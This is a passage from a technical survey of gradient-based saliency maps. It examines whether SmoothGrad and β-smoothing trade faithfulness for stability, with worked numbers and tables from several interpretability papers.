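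Maps built from attention weights are hard to stabilize partly because of the attention layer itself. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the stability they gained through ordinary training often doesn't carry over to these maps, because softmax makes the attention weights sum to one and so constrains their entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Replacing softmax attention with a kernel-based form restored the gains in their transformers, but this changes the model, so it can't stabilize the maps of a transformer already in use.

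## How far a smoothed map departs from the original model

Maps from β-smoothing and SmoothGrad can be stable simply because they describe a smoother surrogate instead of the network that makes the predictions. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the maps less faithful to the network. By one measure, any smoothing moves the map away from the model, while by another, a moderately smoothed map describes the model better than the plain gradient does.

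### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use the plain gradient as their reference. For a network g and a surrogate g̃, they define the explanation gap as

G(g, g̃) = ∫ ‖∇g(x) − ∇g̃(x)‖² dx,

where the integral runs over the data. In the two-neuron network at (0, −0.014), the plain gradient is (0.71, −0.71), and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 gives (0.71, −0.03). The squared difference is 0.46, almost half of the gradient's squared length of 1.

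The plain gradient always has a gap of zero because its surrogate is the network itself. This follows from the definition of the gap, so it isn't evidence that the plain gradient explains a network well. Critics of the plain gradient dispute the assumption behind this definition, that a map should describe the effect of infinitely small changes to the image.

### Smoothing as a low-pass filter

SmoothGrad acts as a low-pass filter on the gradient, removing fast variation and keeping slow variation. A fast wave in the gradient, whose angular frequency k satisfies σk = 2, loses most of its height and adds 75% of its mean squared height to the explanation gap. A slow wave with σk = 0.2 adds only 0.04%.

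Almost all of the gap comes from the network's fast variation, which the surrogate lacks. The gap should therefore be small for a network with little fast variation, even under heavy smoothing.

Taking the gradient multiplies each wave in the network's output by its frequency, so plain gradient maps emphasize fast variation. SmoothGrad combines the gradient with smoothing, which weakens high frequencies, and so responds most strongly to waves with k = 1/σ, whose wavelength is about six times σ. The choice of σ therefore determines which scale of variation the map emphasizes.

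### Expected frequency as a stand-in

Mehrpanah and colleagues do not measure the gap directly, because many explanation methods never construct their surrogate explicitly. They measure how grainy each map looks instead. They replace the scores in a map with their ranks and calculate how much of the pattern's power lies at each spatial frequency ω, averaged over all directions in the image. After scaling these shares S(ω) to sum to 1, they define the map's expected frequency as

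EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω.

Expected frequency is low for a map that changes gradually across the image and high for a speckled one. The absolute difference between the expected frequencies of the plain gradient and the map under test serves as a proxy for the explanation gap.

The filter argument describes how the output varies as pixel values change, while expected frequency describes how the map varies from one pixel to the next. Mehrpanah and colleagues connect the two through the similarity of neighboring pixels. Neighbors with similar values should get similar scores if the network responds smoothly to pixel values, but they can get very different scores if its response has sharp bends.

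Their proof replaces the network with a kernel model, which predicts from an input's similarity to training examples, and reduces the training set to one example. They justify using a stand-in for the true gap by showing that both grow or shrink at the same rate as the kernel's width becomes very large or very small. This doesn't prove that the two measures would rank explanation methods in the same order.

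The table gives expected frequencies, averaged over 1,000 images and scaled by 10⁴, with the estimated gap in brackets. The first two networks were trained on Imagenette and have the same convolutional layout but different activations. The other two are pretrained ImageNet models.

| Map | ReLU network | Softplus network, β = 0.9 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 (0.000) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.263 (0.000) | 0.222 (0.000) |
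| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 (0.007) | 0.205 (0.003) | 0.253 (0.010) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.202 (0.000) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 (0.097) | 0.177 (0.025) | 0.133 (0.130) | 0.181 (0.041) |

(The paper prints 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, but the gap of 0.130 fits only 0.133.)

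SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by 27% on the ReLU network but only about 3% on the softplus network. This fits the filter argument, since the softplus network's plain gradient is already much smoother. In runs with ten random seeds, expected frequency also rose with β on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette at two image sizes.

The gap of zero for guided backpropagation on the softplus network is probably an artifact. The usual implementation changes only the backward pass through ReLUs, so it returns the plain gradient on a network without ReLUs. The same applies to ViT-B16, which uses GELU.

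The small SmoothGrad gap on ViT-B16 doesn't seem to come from its smooth activation. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained this transformer from scratch on Imagenette, its plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU, the reverse of the order their theory predicts. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.000 with both activations. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the activation.

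One possible reason is that the transformer's first layer applies the same linear filters to every patch of the image, so the gradient inside each patch is a weighted sum of the same fixed patterns. Averaging over noise can change the weights in this sum a great deal while leaving the map about as grainy as before.

### What expected frequency misses

Two very different maps can have the same expected frequency. For example, on a row of four pixels, the maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) have the same power at every frequency, so the estimated gap between them is zero. But they highlight different pixels, with a squared difference of 2 and a PCC of −0.33.

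Mehrpanah and colleagues count it as an advantage that shifting or rotating a map leaves its expected frequency unchanged. This is a serious weakness for a saliency map, because people want to know where the high scores are. If smoothing moved the highlighted area from a dog to the grass beside it, the estimated gap could still be zero.

The same problem occurs in practice with Integrated Gradients. It averages gradients along the whole path from a baseline image, so its map can be far from the local gradient, yet its estimated gap on the ReLU network is only 0.007. Two maps can therefore differ even when their expected frequencies are close, although a large difference in expected frequency does show that they differ.

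The softplus column describes a network trained with softplus. The table has no row for β-smoothing, which puts softplus into a network trained with ReLU, where the errors can build up from layer to layer. The plain gradient of the softplus-trained network has a gap of zero as an explanation of that network. If it were used to explain the ReLU network, its expected frequency would be off by 0.390 − 0.202 = 0.188, a larger estimated gap than SmoothGrad's 0.104.

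Finally, expected frequency describes a single map, so it doesn't measure robustness to an attack, which depends on how the map changes when someone alters the image. A map can be smooth across the picture and still move to a different object under attack. Some of the same researchers later ran attacks and found that training with a smoother activation made maps more stable. Those results are much better evidence of robustness than any figure in the table.

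### The accuracy of the smoother networks

Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that their method gives smoother maps without compromising fidelity. This is true of the new network, but their comparison hides a loss of accuracy because they stopped training every Imagenette network at 60% validation accuracy. They did this so that differences in learning speed would not affect the maps. Ordinary training reached 96.3% on the same dataset in experiments by Bhusal and colleagues, though with a different setup.

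In an appendix, Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the limit and trained for about 200 epochs, until learning leveled off. The smoother networks ended with lower validation accuracy. The researchers expected this because a network that can't learn fast variation can't use the information in that variation. They also note that methods for setting the initial weights are better established for ReLU networks, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

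Without the limit, a larger β still gave grainier maps, but the trend was less clear. Batch normalization generally increased the fast variation in the maps considerably, and skip connections increased it slightly. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images had almost no effect, although Smilkov and colleagues had found that it made maps look cleaner.

### Infidelity and larger changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, judge maps by infidelity, the metric that also appeared in the tests of β-smoothing. For a map h and random changes δ to the image, it is

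E[(h(x)·δ − (g(x + δ) − g(x)))²].

The first term is the change in output that the map predicts, and the second is the actual change. Which map has the lowest infidelity depends on the choice of δ. If δ changes one pixel by a vanishingly small amount, it is the plain gradient. For larger changes, it is usually a different map.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two features, a and b, whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At (20, 11.9), raising b by 4 raises the output by 2, although the gradient there is (1, 0), which implies that b has no effect. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives a map close to (0.5, 0.5), which predicts this change correctly. If b rises by only 0.05, the output does not change, so the plain gradient is right and the averaged map is wrong.

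The main MNIST experiment replaced each digit with noise around a black image, so the map had to predict the effect of removing the whole digit. Every map was rescaled by the best constant before scoring. SmoothGrad, with uniform noise of radius 0.2 and 200 copies, lowered infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. It also lowered sensitivity, the largest change in the map among 50 randomly perturbed images, from 0.86 to 0.23.

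As the smoothing radius grew, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity first fell and then rose. Once infidelity began to rise, further smoothing made the map more stable but less faithful to the network's output.

Smoothing helped less on photographs. For changes that removed square patches of the image, and with maps multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad lowered the plain gradient's infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.25 to 0.24 on ImageNet. A map that Yeh and colleagues designed to minimize infidelity under these changes scored 2.27 and 0.04, so smoothing closed only a small part of the gap.

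In a test with people, maps with lower infidelity were generally more useful, but smoothing alone made little difference. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the animal and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at the maps and tried to tell which half the classifier had used:

| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
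|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map that minimizes infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The share of correct answers rose as infidelity fell, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that a map with higher fidelity shows the important feature better. Most of the rise came from the last map. With SmoothGrad, people did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, although its infidelity was almost a third lower than the plain gradient's. The test was small, with two classifiers per person for each type of map. It also favored the last map, which the researchers had built from changes to those same two halves.

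### When averaging helps

Yeh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why averaging can improve a map. Suppose two images are nearly identical and the network responds to a large change in almost the same way at both. If their maps predict very different responses, at least one map must be wrong. A map that is much more fragile than the network must therefore have high infidelity somewhere nearby. Ghorbani and colleagues considered only the network's response to tiny changes, so they reasonably regarded both maps as correct.

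Averaging helps if the errors of nearby maps cancel. Yeh and colleagues prove that the smoothed map's infidelity is at most

C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)

times the average infidelity of the maps it combines. C₂ is never above 1, and it is small when the errors have different signs and cancel. C₁ is small when the network responds to the change δ in much the same way at all the noisy copies. (The theorem as printed allows C₁ up to 1/√2, but the denominator is positive only when C₁ is below 1/4.)

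Smoothing over a wider area tends to cancel more errors, but it also includes images where the network behaves differently. This could explain why infidelity fell and then rose on MNIST. The theorem doesn't give the point at which infidelity starts to rise, because C₁ and C₂ depend on the network and the data.

### Two reference maps

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how researchers define the properties of explanations, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers often use one term for different quantities. Fidelity is a good example. When the changes δ are Gaussian with standard deviation s, expanding the square in the definition of infidelity gives

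infidelity of h = s²‖h − h_s‖² + a constant,

where h_s is the exact SmoothGrad map with σ = s. The constant depends on the network and on s, but not on h. The map with the lowest infidelity is therefore SmoothGrad with noise of the same size as the changes. As s approaches zero, h_s approaches the plain gradient wherever that exists, and ‖h − h_s‖² becomes the squared difference inside the explanation gap.

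Both measures use the squared distance from a reference map. Mehrpanah and colleagues use the exact local gradient as the reference, while Yeh and colleagues measure how well the map describes a wider neighborhood. A SmoothGrad map can be far from the exact gradient and still describe the neighborhood well, so the two results don't contradict each other.

In the two-neuron network at (0, −0.014), with s = 0.2, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0.048 and the SmoothGrad map has 0.030. The 0.030 is the constant, and no single list of scores can go below it, because any such list describes a linear function and the network is nonlinear within the neighborhood.

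SmoothGrad matches Agarwal and colleagues' version of LIME, which supports the same reading because LIME summarizes the network's behavior around the image rather than finding the local gradient. A SmoothGrad map therefore describes the original network accurately as an average over a neighborhood of size σ, but it misleads a reader who takes it for the network's response at the image itself.

β-smoothing has a weaker claim to this defense. Averaging uses the outputs of the original network, but a softplus copy computes new outputs of its own. With several layers, its gradient need not be the best linear summary of the ReLU network over any neighborhood.

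### Maps that resemble another model's

A smoothed map may also be less specific to the network it explains. *SAM* measures how similar an ordinary ResNet-50's SmoothGrad maps are to the plain gradient maps of a ResNet-50 that other researchers had adversarially trained. The two are clearly different classifiers, with ImageNet accuracies of 75.6% and 56.3%. The comparison uses 1,735 images that both classified correctly.

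The similarity, measured by SSIM, rose steadily as the number of noisy copies increased from 0 to 800, reaching about 1.4 times its original level. Guided backpropagation also raised the average similarity, from 0.239 to 0.377. The researchers warn that cleaning up a map this way could mislead people about which model they are looking at.

Because σ stays the same, more copies reduce the sampling error without changing the surrogate. The trend therefore suggests that the blurred ResNet itself has gradients somewhat like those of the adversarially trained one. This is plausible, since adversarial training also makes a network's output vary more smoothly around each image.

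The resemblance doesn't prove that smoothing removes information about the network. Two classifiers that label an image correctly may rely on some of the same features, and removing speckle from one map would make that overlap easier to detect. The similarity also remains low after smoothing. If the SSIM started at 0.239, a 1.4-fold increase brings it to only about 0.33, on a scale where identical maps score 1.

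Yeh and colleagues tested more directly how specific the maps are to the network, by randomizing the last layer of a ResNet-50 and comparing its maps before and after. A lower correlation means the map depends more on the network's weights. With signed scores, the rank correlation was 0.17 for the plain gradient and 0.10 for SmoothGrad. With absolute values, which most heatmaps show, it was 0.57 and 0.62. SmoothGrad was therefore slightly more specific with signed scores and slightly less specific with absolute values, which gives little support to the idea that it makes maps generic.

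### Whether robustness must cost fidelity

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that the loss of fidelity from smoothing depends on the model. They prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model already provides robust explanations. For other models, smoothing with a kernel, as SmoothGrad does, makes explanations strictly more robust but can reduce their fidelity. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and report supporting results for six explanation methods and four network architectures.

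An MNIST experiment by Yeh and colleagues fits the first part of this argument. Adversarial training lowered the infidelity of the plain gradient, multiplied by the input, from 2.42 to 0.36. Adding SmoothGrad then lowered it only to 0.35. But infidelity is measured in squared units of output, so a network whose output changes less can have lower infidelity even if its maps are no more accurate in relative terms.

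The second part is also compatible with the MNIST results. Tan and Tian show that a more robust explanation can have lower fidelity, but not that every increase in robustness lowers fidelity. On MNIST, infidelity fell at first as smoothing increased, then rose.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, define the loss of fidelity more strictly, as the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, so by their definition smoothing can never improve fidelity. They prove an upper limit on this loss proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input values, and conclude that the loss grows with σ. But the loss need not rise just because its upper limit does. For large σ it must level off, because a network with bounded weights has gradients of bounded length.

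A limit proportional to σ also can't hold for ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 just above its kink, but its average slope over Gaussian noise there is about 1/2. This is true for any σ, however small, if the input is close enough to the kink. Even very light smoothing can therefore change the map substantially for some images.

Ye and Farnia study one benefit of smoothing, stability to retraining. They trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared the networks' maps of the same test image. The SmoothGrad maps could be considerably more alike than the plain gradient maps. Ye and Farnia point out that this stability does not imply robustness to attacks, because the comparison uses an unaltered image.

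They also suggest that the right balance depends on what the map is for. A developer who wants to know why one network misclassified an image needs a map faithful to that network, including its peculiarities. A medical researcher who uses a network to find which part of the eye shows signs of anemia needs a pattern that would reappear if the network were trained on different patients. Smoothing may make the maps of different networks more alike, which would help the researcher but could mislead the developer.
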